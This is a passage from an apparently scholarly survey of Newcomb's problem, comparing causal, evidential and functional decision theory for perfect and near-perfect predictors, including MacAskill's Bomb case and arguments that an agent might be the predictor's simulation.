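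When R reaches 1, the probability of two combinations of choice and prediction falls to zero. The agent is certain that it won't take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find nothing. The dominance argument uses these outcomes, so a one-boxer can object that a rational agent shouldn't be swayed by outcomes it regards as impossible. Without those outcomes, the table contains only $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

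*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) argues that one-boxing is the right choice when the payoff table is properly constructed. It takes this to support the view that God's foreknowledge depends counterfactually on what people will do, so that if a person were to act differently, God would have foreseen something different.

Causal decision theorists reply that an outcome can have probability zero and still be what *would* have happened. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, illustrates this with a case in which the agent is certain that the predictor is accurate. The agent chooses between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Each contains $100 if the predictor forecast Lefty and $10 if it forecast Righty. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A CDT agent is indifferent, because either box would yield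 the same amount whatever the predictor forecast.

Gallow imagines a friend who can see into both boxes. Whether the friend saw $100 in each or $10 in each, paying $90 for Lefty would look like throwing money away. According to Gallow, the agent controls what it may rationally *believe* about the money and mistakes this for control over the money. A defender of EDT can answer that people who pay $50 for Lefty go home with $50, while people who take Righty for free go home with $10. This is the old dispute about why one-boxers are rich, which certainty about the prediction has not settled.

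The first premise may be attractive partly because "infallible" is ambiguous. Ahmed uses it for a predictor that is certainly correct in fact, but it could also mean one that *could not have been* wrong, whatever the agent had done. The nationality predictor is infallible only in the first sense. Suppose every Scot one-boxes and every English person two-boxes. A predictor that looks only at nationality then has an R of 1, but its responsiveness (Δ) is zero. A Scot who took both boxes would get $1,001,000, and the predictor's record is perfect only because no Scot does.

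One-boxing is clearly right if the prediction would have been different had the agent chosen differently. But an R of 1 doesn't establish that the prediction depends on the choice in this way, and someone could claim the same dependence for a predictor with an R of 0.99.

Causal decision theorists accordingly tend to treat certainty and near-certainty together. According to the *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel considers problems in which agents are "sure, or nearly sure" that someone has already predicted whatever they will do. He thinks Newcomb's problem has a rational solution but some of the others have none, because no choice would survive the agent's own reflection on it. Gallow treats Death's forecast of which city the agent will visit as perfect only to simplify the arithmetic. If the forecast is perfect, CDT's value for going to Aleppo equals the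 agent's probability of going to Damascus, and vice versa, so CDT always favours the city the agent thinks it is less likely to visit. At R = 0.99 the values shift slightly, but the advice still changes when the agent's probability of going to either city crosses 50%.

### Certainty about the future

A perfect predictor begins to resemble an oracle that sees the future. Gallow uses *foreknowledge* only for beliefs caused by the future events they are about. He argues that foreknowledge creates no new trouble for CDT, though several philosophers have thought it does.

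In one of Gallow's cases, Santa has given a toy to either the agent or its sister and a lump of coal to the other. The agent can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle announces that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. On Christopher Hitchcock's theory, an agent that wants the toy should put the sticker on its own gift. Gallow thinks this repeats the mistake about Lefty, since the sticker doesn't change what Santa has wrapped. He sees no reason for a causal decision theorist to care whether the evidence comes from a good prediction or from seeing the future.

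In a second case, an agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle reports that the coin will land tails. If CDT evaluates the bet using the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth $25 and the agent should take it, which is bad advice. Gallow concludes that CDT must hold fixed everything causally independent of the act, including how the coin actually lands, which makes the bet worth −$50. This repair also applies to ordinary perfect predictors, because it keeps the contents of the box fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently.

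But an agent can know an outcome without knowing that it would happen whatever they did. Suppose an agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three and involves no bet. The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails. Gallow points out that if the agent flips the white coin to avoid losing $90, the prophecy was about the white coin and is no evidence of how the black one would have landed. The agent has then turned down a bet with an expected value of $30.

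If c is the agent's probability of flipping the black coin, CDT values flipping it at $30 − $120c. It recommends the black coin if c is below 25% and the white coin if c is above 25%. So once the agent becomes confident of flipping one coin, CDT recommends the other. Gallow considers this instability a real defect in CDT, but an old one, since Death's forecast produces it without any oracle.

Sometimes an agent should give up its foreknowledge entirely. If an oracle announces that an agent will take $1 when it could have $100, the agent should still take the $100 and conclude that the oracle was wrong or that the agent misremembered the prophecy. Gallow applies this to a case from Reuben Stern in which smoking blackens the lungs, blackened lungs cause cancer, and the oracle says that the agent's lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that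 the agent is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs, and replies that smoking would then be the cause of the agent's death.

Here it does matter whether the oracle is perfect. An agent that is completely certain of the prophecy, and equally certain that only smoking blackens lungs, is certain that it will smoke. It gives refraining probability zero, and the standard formula for conditional probability divides by that zero, so EDT can't evaluate refraining. Any chance of error lets EDT evaluate it, but the size of that chance can then determine what EDT recommends. Suppose a rare gene also blackens lungs. If the oracle errs one time in a million and one person in a thousand has the gene, an agent that refrains should think it has the gene, and EDT would permit smoking. If only one person in a billion has the gene, refraining is instead good evidence that the oracle erred and that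 the agent's lungs will stay healthy. So the second premise of the continuity argument doesn't hold in general, because a tiny error rate can matter when the alternative explanations are just as improbable.

### Bets on the laws of nature

If the laws of nature are deterministic, then the laws and the state of the distant past together settle what every agent will do, so they are in effect a perfect predictor. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have used this to construct a dilemma for CDT. Fusco (2023) sets out the dilemma and tries to answer it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

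Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent is very confident in. Let H be the proposition that initial conditions in the distant past were such that, under D, the agent raises its hand. The agent considers two bets.

| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $100 if D is true | $1,000,000 if H is true |
| Keep hand down | $100 if D is false | $1,000 for certain, plus $1,000,000 if H is true |

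In the first bet, raising the hand seems right, because D is probably true. The second bet is Newcomb's problem with the distant past in place of the box, so a causal decision theorist keeps the hand down. Elga proved that no single set of probabilities can justify both choices under CDT, however small the sure prize in the second bet.

The proof starts from two combinations that can't occur. If D and H are both true, the agent raises its hand, and if D is true and H is false, it doesn't. Elga assumes that these combinations keep probability zero even when the agent is only supposing that it performs an act. Write P↑ for the agent's probabilities when it supposes raising its hand and P↓ for its probabilities when it supposes keeping it down. Supposing that the hand goes up, D can be true only if H is, so H is at least as probable as D. Supposing that it stays down, H can be true only if D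 is false. And raising the hand in the first bet requires D to be more probable under one supposition than not-D is under the other. Putting these together gives

P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D) > P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H).

So H must be more probable if the agent raises its hand than if it doesn't. But keeping the hand down in the second bet for an arbitrarily small sure prize requires H to be no more probable if the agent raises it. The agent can't satisfy both requirements.

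This dilemma depends on determinism in a way that Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on R = 1. A CDT agent can suppose that it takes both boxes and finds the million, even if it is certain that this won't happen, because the event can be described without contradiction. In Elga's case, D, H and a lowered hand contradict one another, so the agent can't hold both the laws and the past fixed while it supposes doing otherwise. Fusco quotes a question from Cian Dorr about which of the two not to hold fixed, and remarks that either answer seems very strange.

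Suppose that D gave the agent a one-in-a-billion chance of departing from what the initial conditions favour. The forbidden combinations would then be possible, though extremely improbable. A CDT agent could hold the laws and the past fixed under either supposition, and could bet on D in the first problem and take the sure $1,000 in the second. The expected values barely change but the contradiction disappears, which makes this the clearest case in which a perfect predictor differs from a nearly perfect one.

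Fusco accepts the zero probabilities but questions Elga's assumption that the agent evaluates both bets with the same probabilities. Fusco argues that an agent's probabilities for its own acts can change as it deliberates about the prizes, and that its beliefs about the prediction will change with them.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent in New Jersey who is initially 75% confident of staying in Hoboken instead of riding a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast Secaucus. CDT initially values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. As the agent acts on these values, it becomes more confident that it will stay and that the $10 is there. In a separate problem, the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if it forecast Hoboken, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Following CDT, the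 agent goes to Secaucus, and on the way it grows confident that the predictor foresaw this. The agent starts with the same probabilities in both problems but chooses differently, and each choice looks right by the probabilities it has when it acts. She thinks an agent can likewise raise its hand for the first bet and keep it down for the second.

If someone offers both bets at once, their payoffs add up, which creates a new decision problem. With a prize of $100 for betting on D, keeping the hand down still pays more whatever the laws and the past are like. With a prize of $2,000, keeping the hand down no longer dominates, and CDT may recommend raising it while still recommending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

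Fusco's reply shows that CDT can permit the sensible pair of choices, but it is less clear that CDT requires them. Under the version of CDT she prefers, the agent in New Jersey may end up in either town, because each choice looks best to someone who is confident of making it. If the bet on D works the same way, CDT would also allow the agent to talk itself into betting against a theory it firmly believes.

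She also discusses James Joyce's more radical response. If D is true, the agent isn't really facing a decision, because one of its options is physically impossible, although it doesn't know which. Joyce concludes that the agent can ignore the possibility that D is true. In the first bet, keeping the hand down wins whenever D is false, so his view, taken literally, gives the strange advice to bet against D however strong the evidence for it.

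### When the agent can defy the forecast

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast hidden until the agent has acted. An agent that learns the forecast first may be able to do the opposite, for example by taking $100 after an oracle announces that it will take $1. With transparent boxes, an agent that one-boxes only when the million is missing makes any simple forecast of its choice wrong. The predictor's success rate against this agent is zero, so lowering the required R from 1 to 0.99 doesn't make the problem consistent.

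MacDermott and colleagues describe two solutions. One, from Christopher Meacham, is to forbid agents to follow such rules. The other, which they adopt, is to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing the million*. They generalise this to say that a problem is well defined only if an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. This dependence may be causal, logical or merely evidential.

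Under this condition, a perfect predictor correctly forecasts that the defiant agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent sees the empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing. Although the agent one-boxes, the forecast is right, because it was about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent sees the million in those cases and takes both boxes, so it averages $10,010 overall.

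With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so that observation has probability zero for the agent. EDT and CDT both condition on what the agent observes, and the usual formula is undefined when the observation has probability zero. If the predictor is very slightly unreliable, the agent sees the million about once in a million games. The formulas then apply, and both theories recommend taking the extra $1,000. Such rare errors have little effect on the average payoff, but they ensure that every agent could face the choice with the million in view.

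Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel make a related point in their work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that prepare for the worst case among the hypotheses they consider possible. They call a problem *pseudocausal* if, roughly, two decision rules can't lead to different outcomes just because they differ in behaviour that never occurs. Against a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes both boxes always finds the second one empty, while an agent that takes both only if the second is empty always finds the million. The two agents would act the same in front of an empty box, so their outcomes differ only because of what the first *would* have done with a full box, which it never meets. The problem is therefore not pseudocausal.

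If the predictor makes rare random errors, an agent with the first rule sometimes finds a full box and takes both, which an agent with the second rule never does. The two rules now lead to different actions in a situation that can occur, so the problem is pseudocausal. A small error rate therefore turns a problem that violates the condition into one that satisfies it, while barely changing the payoffs.

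### The Bomb case

Rare errors also mean that an agent can follow a good rule and knowingly bring disaster on itself. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if she forecast that the agent would take Right. If the bomb is there, taking Left will burn the agent slowly to death. The predictor, who died long ago, made her forecast by simulating the agent, and she errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

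Under EDT and CDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, it should take Left, because FDT evaluates rules without conditioning on what the agent sees. Suppose the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb, and let V be the dollar value the agent puts on its life. If the agent's rule is to take Left even when it sees the bomb, its expected cost is V/10²⁴, because it meets the bomb only if the predictor errs. If its rule is to take Right when it sees the bomb, its expected cost is almost exactly $100. Judged before the agent sees anything, the Left rule is therefore better if V is below $10²⁶. Ten billion people following that rule could each face the problem 10¹⁴ times before we should expect one death.

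MacAskill objects that none of this helps the agent in front of the bomb. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that knows the state of the world and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle here, since the agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and says a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. He finds FDT's advice in this case much less plausible than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

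Defenders of FDT answer that the agent has lost a bet at odds of 10²⁴ to 1 in its favour. Losing such a bet does not make it a bad one. But a gambler who has lost cannot get the money back, while MacAskill's agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. To defend taking Left, one must say that the agent should follow the rule even *after* learning that it has lost. FDT's defenders do say this, because the predictor almost certainly leaves a bomb for an agent that would pay to avoid it.

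MacAskill thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT achieves the most utility, they blur the distinction between evaluating acts and evaluating the procedures and characters that produce them. The best procedure may sometimes produce a bad act, so on his view the agent could be right to want the Left rule before the prediction and still be wrong to take Left in front of the bomb. Supporters of FDT reject this separation. They want a theory to recommend the acts that its recommended rules produce, and they accept that in rare cases the agent will die as a result.

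The case also shows how much a tiny error rate can matter when the stakes are lopsided.

| Predictor's error rate | The Left rule is better in advance if the agent values its life below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about $10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | about $10²⁶ |
| 0 | any finite amount |

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent that values its life at $10 million should, under FDT, follow the rule of taking Right if the predictor errs once in 10,000 cases, and the rule of taking Left if she errs once in a million. In Newcomb's problem, an error rate of 0.1% makes no difference to the choice under EDT or FDT, which changes only when the predictor's reliability falls to .5005. If the error rate is exactly zero, no agent that would take Left ever sees a bomb, so no one is harmed in the way MacAskill's objection describes.

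No real agent could be sure of an error rate like 1 in 10²⁴. Suppose that, before seeing anything, an agent with the Left rule gives a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that the predictor just tosses a fair coin. When the agent sees the bomb, a coin toss becomes about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely an explanation as a mistake by a genuine predictor. The agent should conclude that its rule had no influence on the bomb. The possibility of a coin-tosser also affects which rule is better before the agent sees anything, because half the agents that meet a coin-tosser will find a bomb. If the agent values its life at $10 million, even FDT recommends the Right rule once the probability of a coin-tosser exceeds about 1 in 50,000. These doubts don't answer MacAskill's objection, because he stipulates that the agent doesn't have them. But they may explain some of the horror at taking Left,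 since anyone who actually found a bomb in the box would have good reason to doubt what they had heard about the predictor.

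## What should an agent do if it might be the predictor's simulation?

A predictor that uses simulation forecasts an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent, which faces the same two boxes. If the copy is good enough, neither can tell which one it is. An agent that knows how the predictor works therefore can't be sure that the predictor has already decided what to put in the opaque box, because the agent may be the copy whose choice will inform that decision.

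Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, used this uncertainty to argue for one-boxing on causal grounds. If the agent is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If it is the original, its choice affects only which boxes it takes. Both effects run forward in time, so the argument needs no backward causation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the argument also differs from FDT. An FDT agent reasons as if it controlled both its own act and the prediction, whereas Neal's agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

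The computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at similar ideas independently and explains them in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He considers himself a one-boxer, and these ideas provide the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. He also argues that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the person. Someone could base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need to know practically everything about them. Aaronson calls this prediction task "you-complete", borrowing "complete" from computer science, where it describes a problem whose solution would also solve every other problem in its class.

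Neal finds it strange that other writers described predictors that use simulation but didn't see that the agent might be the simulation. In 1979, Lewis imagined someone predicting his choice by copying him atom for atom and putting the replica in a replica of his predicament, but Lewis didn't consider that he might be the replica.

### The value of taking one box

Neal's 2026 calculation assumes that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and that the copy wants the original to get the money. The original's winnings then depend on which of the two the agent is and on what the other one does.

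| The agent is | The agent takes | Winnings if the other takes one box | Winnings if the other takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| the original | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| the copy | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| the copy | both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It gains $1,000 if the agent is the original but loses $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, whatever the other one does. The CDT value of one-boxing therefore exceeds that of two-boxing by

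0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

R measures how often the copy and the original make the same choice. It does not appear in this calculation because a CDT agent ignores what its own choice suggests about the other's.

An EDT agent does use R, because it expects the other one to match its choice with probability R:

Value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

Value of two-boxing = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

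The $500,500 is the average of $0 and $1,001,000, the possible winnings when the two choose differently. Subtracting leaves a margin of $999,000 × R, which is about twice the CDT margin when R is close to 1. Neal explains that two agents make the decision and each contributes $499,500, so the full benefit when both one-box is $999,000. CDT counts only one agent's contribution.

CDT doesn't need even odds to recommend one-boxing. If *w* is the agent's probability of being the copy, one-boxing is better when

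w × $1,000,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

which means that w is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it is the original should still take one box, by a margin of $9,010.

### Errors in the copy and errors in the box

Neal's CDT margin is the same at every R only because he assumes that all the predictor's errors come from differences between the copy and the original. A predictor can also run a perfect copy and make mistakes afterwards. Neal mentions one such case, in which a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly, but he doesn't calculate its effect.

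Suppose the copy always chooses as the original does and the assistant makes a random mistake 1% of the time. R is then 0.99. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 instead of $1,000,000. On Neal's other assumptions, the CDT margin becomes

0.5 × $980,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500.

| Source of the 1% error | CDT margin for one-boxing | EDT margin for one-boxing |
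|---|---|---|
| The copy and the original sometimes choose differently | $499,500 | $989,010 |
| The assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly | $489,500 | $979,000 |

The gap grows as R falls. If the assistant causes all the errors, CDT recommends one-boxing only when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the standard EDT calculation. If the errors come from a poor copy, CDT recommends one-boxing at any R, provided the agent still gives even odds to being the copy. That condition is hard to believe when R is low. Neal doubts that a copy that matches the original only 70% of the time could be good enough to leave the agent unsure which one it is.

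### Three copies and a majority vote

A predictor whose copies are imperfect might run several and go by the majority. Neal considers three copies of an agent that one-boxes with probability p, where each copy and the original randomise independently. At least two of the three copies take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the original's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The best policy is to one-box with probability 0.999833, which is worth about $1,000,000.08.

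The extra eight cents come from taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. This earns the original an average of 17 cents from the transparent box. The original loses the million only if two copies take both boxes in the same game, which costs an average of about eight cents.

An agent that doesn't know which of the four it is reaches the same answer. It has a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, but a copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The margin for one-boxing is therefore

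(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

and this is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. If p rises above the best value, the margin becomes negative and the agent will want to lower p again. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that the copies and the original are really one person who must always make the same choice.

But causal reasoning does not guarantee this result. If p is zero, a single copy that takes one box can't change the majority, so the margin is −$250 and the agent has no reason to stop taking both boxes. The original then gets $1,000. An agent that reasons causally can therefore settle on either the best policy or one worth about a thousandth as much, depending on what it expects its copies to do.

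### How likely is it that the agent is a copy?

When there is always exactly one copy, it is natural for the agent to assign even odds to being that copy. The odds are harder to set if the number of copies depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. On heads, it runs no copy and decides at random whether to fill the box. The predictor is right 75% of the time, so before the game starts, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

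An agent in this game needs a *self-locating* belief, which is a belief about its own place in the world. The standard puzzle about such beliefs is Sleeping Beauty. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on the second waking she doesn't remember the first. "Halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she was bound to wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only a third of the wakings in a long series of experiments would follow heads.

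In the predictor's game, a halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the copy, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Under CDT, one-boxing beats two-boxing by an expected $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder, so both take one box.

A thirder and a halfer who both follow CDT can disagree when the predictor seldom runs a copy. Suppose it does so in 0.15% of games and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes R 0.50075. Adopting a one-boxing policy in advance is then worth $500 more than adopting a two-boxing policy. The thirder calculates that one-boxing gains her $499, but the halfer calculates that it loses her $249, so she takes both boxes. As R rises in games of this type, the thirder switches to one-boxing at 0.5005, exactly where it becomes the better policy, and the halfer switches at about 0.501.

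Neal argued for the thirder's answer in 2006. He proposed that people should update on everything they remember, but only on the fact that *somebody* has those memories, not on the fact that they are that person. Somebody is roughly twice as likely to have exactly Beauty's present experiences if she wakes twice rather than once, so those experiences are evidence for tails.

Critics object that this kind of reasoning makes people too confident that the world contains many observers. If two cosmologies were equally plausible, one with about ten intelligent species and the other with about ten trillion, a "presumptuous philosopher" would favour the second by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment would change their mind. Neal answers that the reasoning is correct if the theories differ only in how densely observers are spread, but that no clear conclusion follows if they differ in the size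 of the universe. The objection has little force anyway when the simulator is known, because the agent already knows how many copies each result of the coin toss produces.

### When can CDT justify the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can always endorse the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. In their version of CDT, the agent looks for a *ratifiable* policy, which is one it has no reason to depart from in the decision at hand if it expects to follow that policy everywhere else.

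The argument starts from a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, when everyone involved is an exact copy of the agent, the best policy is always ratifiable for a thirder. A small change of policy takes effect wherever the agent or a copy decides, so its total effect is the sum of its effects in those places, weighted by how often each occurs. Thirders use the same weights when they work out where they might be. If a single act looks better to them than their policy, a small shift towards that act would also have been better in advance.

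Cooper and colleagues allow the predictor's behaviour to be any function of the agent's policy, since a predictor need not behave like an exact copy of the agent. The results they can prove depend on the function's shape.

| Shape of the function | Beliefs that the agent can use | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | It may be one of a fixed number of copies | The best policy is ratifiable |
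| Continuous | It may be one of an ever larger number of copies | Ratifiable policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies |
| Differentiable | It may be one of a number of copies that depends on its policy, or it may simply be the predictor | The best policy is ratifiable |
| Discontinuous | None that always works | In some problems, no reasonable belief makes the best policy ratifiable |

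They illustrate the results with Dorothea, who plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. When Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

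1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

That is exactly how Theodora would behave if she ran three copies of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Copies would then make six of the seven decisions, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a copy. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is ratifiable and worth about 2.19. Two other policies are also ratifiable. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a CDT agent may choose the best policy.

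In a second version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This is not a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of copies reproduces Theodora's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues instead look only at how her behaviour responds to small changes in Dorothea's policy, which is enough because ratifiability concerns small departures. Dorothea can imagine copies that reproduce those responses, or she can give some probability to being Theodora herself. Under the rule Cooper and colleagues call "Generalised Generalised Thirding", that probability is higher the faster Theodora's behaviour changes with Dorothea's policy. With either approach, Dorothea's best policy, cooperating every time, is ratifiable.

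It is doubtful that these probabilities are really beliefs about where Dorothea is. With imagined copies, her probability of making one of Theodora's decisions is 2/3. Under Generalised Generalised Thirding, it is 5/6 in the worked example, but other values would work equally well, and no evidence favours one figure over another. Even in the simpler cases, a predictor that runs three copies behaves just like one that runs four and ignores one of them. If the copies are real, the agent could in principle discover how many there are. If they are only a way of describing the predictor's behaviour, the probabilities serve only to make the calculation come out right.

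The method also applies regardless of why the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if a predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent would see no benefit in later committing itself to one-boxing. They define the best policy in the evidential way, so one-boxing still counts as best. A CDT agent could then justify one-boxing only by giving some probability to being the outcome of a DNA test. The definitions also cover the smoking lesion, where someone whose policy was evidence about her lesion would have to consider that she might be the lesion. A causal decision theorist has little reason to accept such beliefs, but this objection doesn't apply to a simulator that really runs a copy of the agent.

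### Where the method fails

The impossibility result for discontinuous functions assumes that an agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The difficulty appears with the predictor that always forecasts the more likely choice under the agent's plan. If this predictor also fills the box when both choices are equally likely, the best policy is to one-box with probability exactly 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500.

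That policy is ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between the two acts, so its possible influence on the prediction must exactly offset the $1,000 it gives up if it is the original. If the sure prize were $2,000, the same policy would be best, but the offset would have to be twice as large. Cooper and colleagues don't let an agent's beliefs about where it is depend on the size of the prizes, so no single belief of this kind can justify the best policy at both amounts.

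Their results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently. In one example, the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. The predictor runs a copy and puts $3 in the box that the copy did not take. If the copy declines, the predictor picks a box at random. If the agent and its copy choose between the boxes by independent coin tosses, the agent finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But if their coins always land the same way, the agent never finds the money, and its best policy is to decline. That policy isn't ratifiable, because an agent that expects its copy to decline will want to pay $1 for an even chance of winning $3 if it is the original.

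### Does a good forecast require a copy?

The causal argument for one-boxing applies only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Aaronson argues that reliable prediction requires a copy, because a person could base the choice on a detail such as a childhood friend's name. But people will usually base it on something more predictable. The nationality predictor reaches an R of 0.99 without copying anyone, so a high success rate alone does not show that a predictor runs a copy. To show that, the predictor would have to succeed with people whose choices depend on details that no simple indicator captures.

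Neal's version of the claim is more modest. He thinks that prediction by categories can work moderately well, but that an R of about 0.9999 would require simulating people's thoughts and surroundings. Some people's choices might depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface or whether a pencil lead breaks while they are calculating. The two success rates therefore imply different kinds of predictor, and CDT gives different advice about them, so Neal has a reason to two-box at 0.9 and one-box at 0.9999 that doesn't depend on the size of the error. This difference also weakens an argument for EDT, because people who feel that one-boxing must be right when R is almost 1 may be responding to a case where CDT also recommends one-boxing.

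No one knows whether a human being could be simulated this accurately. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown state exactly, so a perfect simulation is impossible, but a rougher one might be enough if thought depends only on coarse features of the brain. Neal suspects that a rougher simulation could produce a conscious being very like the original, but that for some people the simulated being would often choose differently from the original.

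Digital agents are easier to copy than humans. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary computer, put the copy in the same artificial environment and run it faster to forecast the original's choice perfectly. He isn't sure that such an agent should choose as a human should, because it is unclear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two.

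The simulation might also work without having experiences. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind is conscious. He adds that if it isn't, a person who knows she is conscious also knows she isn't the simulation, and she should treat the predictor like one that uses categories. Cooper and colleagues suggest that experience may not matter. If something in the predictor is certain to act as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy. The argument would then still apply to unconscious simulations, but it would lose what made it an ordinary causal argument, which was the agent's uncertainty about who is having its present thoughts.

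### Would the copy care about the money?

The copy will never spend the million, and the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has answered. Neal accepts that a copy with no concern for the original would have nothing at stake. An agent that wouldn't care about the original if it were the copy should decide as if it were the original, so CDT would again recommend taking two boxes and EDT one.

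He thinks this indifference would be bizarre, since the copy thinks almost the same thoughts as the original and can't rule out being the original. He also doubts that it is coherent. Someone who cares only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, has to explain why they care about their future self, who will also differ somewhat from them.

An egoist could answer that her future self will develop from her present self, whereas the original will not develop from the copy. Neal's own conditions for a standard Newcomb problem create another difficulty. They rule out acting to affect what another participant receives, so his argument works only if the original doesn't count as "another participant" from the copy's point of view.

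With the usual prizes, though, the copy needs to care only slightly about the original. If the agent is equally likely to be either one, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the copy values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. Similar arithmetic addresses a worry that Neal sets aside, that an agent which might be a simulation has little reason to believe in an original or a real million. At the same odds, one-boxing is still better if a simulated choice has more than a 0.1% chance of affecting real money.

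### Could the agent know that it is the original?

Under CDT, an agent should take both boxes only if it is nearly certain that it is the original, with less than a 1/1,001 chance of being a copy. If it starts at even odds, it needs evidence that is more than 1,000 times as likely for an original as for a copy. A feeling of being real isn't enough, since a good copy has the same feeling.

A reliable simulator also has to keep such evidence from the agent. Suppose originals see a clock and copies do not. An agent that knew this could take one box when there was no clock and both boxes when there was one. The predictor would see the copy take one box and would then fill the opaque box, so the original would leave with $1,001,000. The predictor would be wrong about every such agent. If many agents are willing to exploit such a difference, a high R is evidence that they can't find one.

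Some differences between an agent and its simulation don't make the predictor less accurate but still block the causal argument. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each knows from her shoes which twin she is, yet their choices may still be correlated. To restore the best policy, Cooper and colleagues let an agent give some probability to being a party whose observations differ from its own. Taken literally, this would require a twin in red shoes to believe that she may be the one in blue.

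The same issue matters in MacAskill's Bomb case, where the predictor forecasts by simulation and the agent sees a bomb in the Left box. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* defends paying $100 for the Right box, arguing that the agent has "no uncertainty" about what will happen if it takes Left. But if the predictor shows a bomb to its simulated copy of the agent, an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether the bomb is real.

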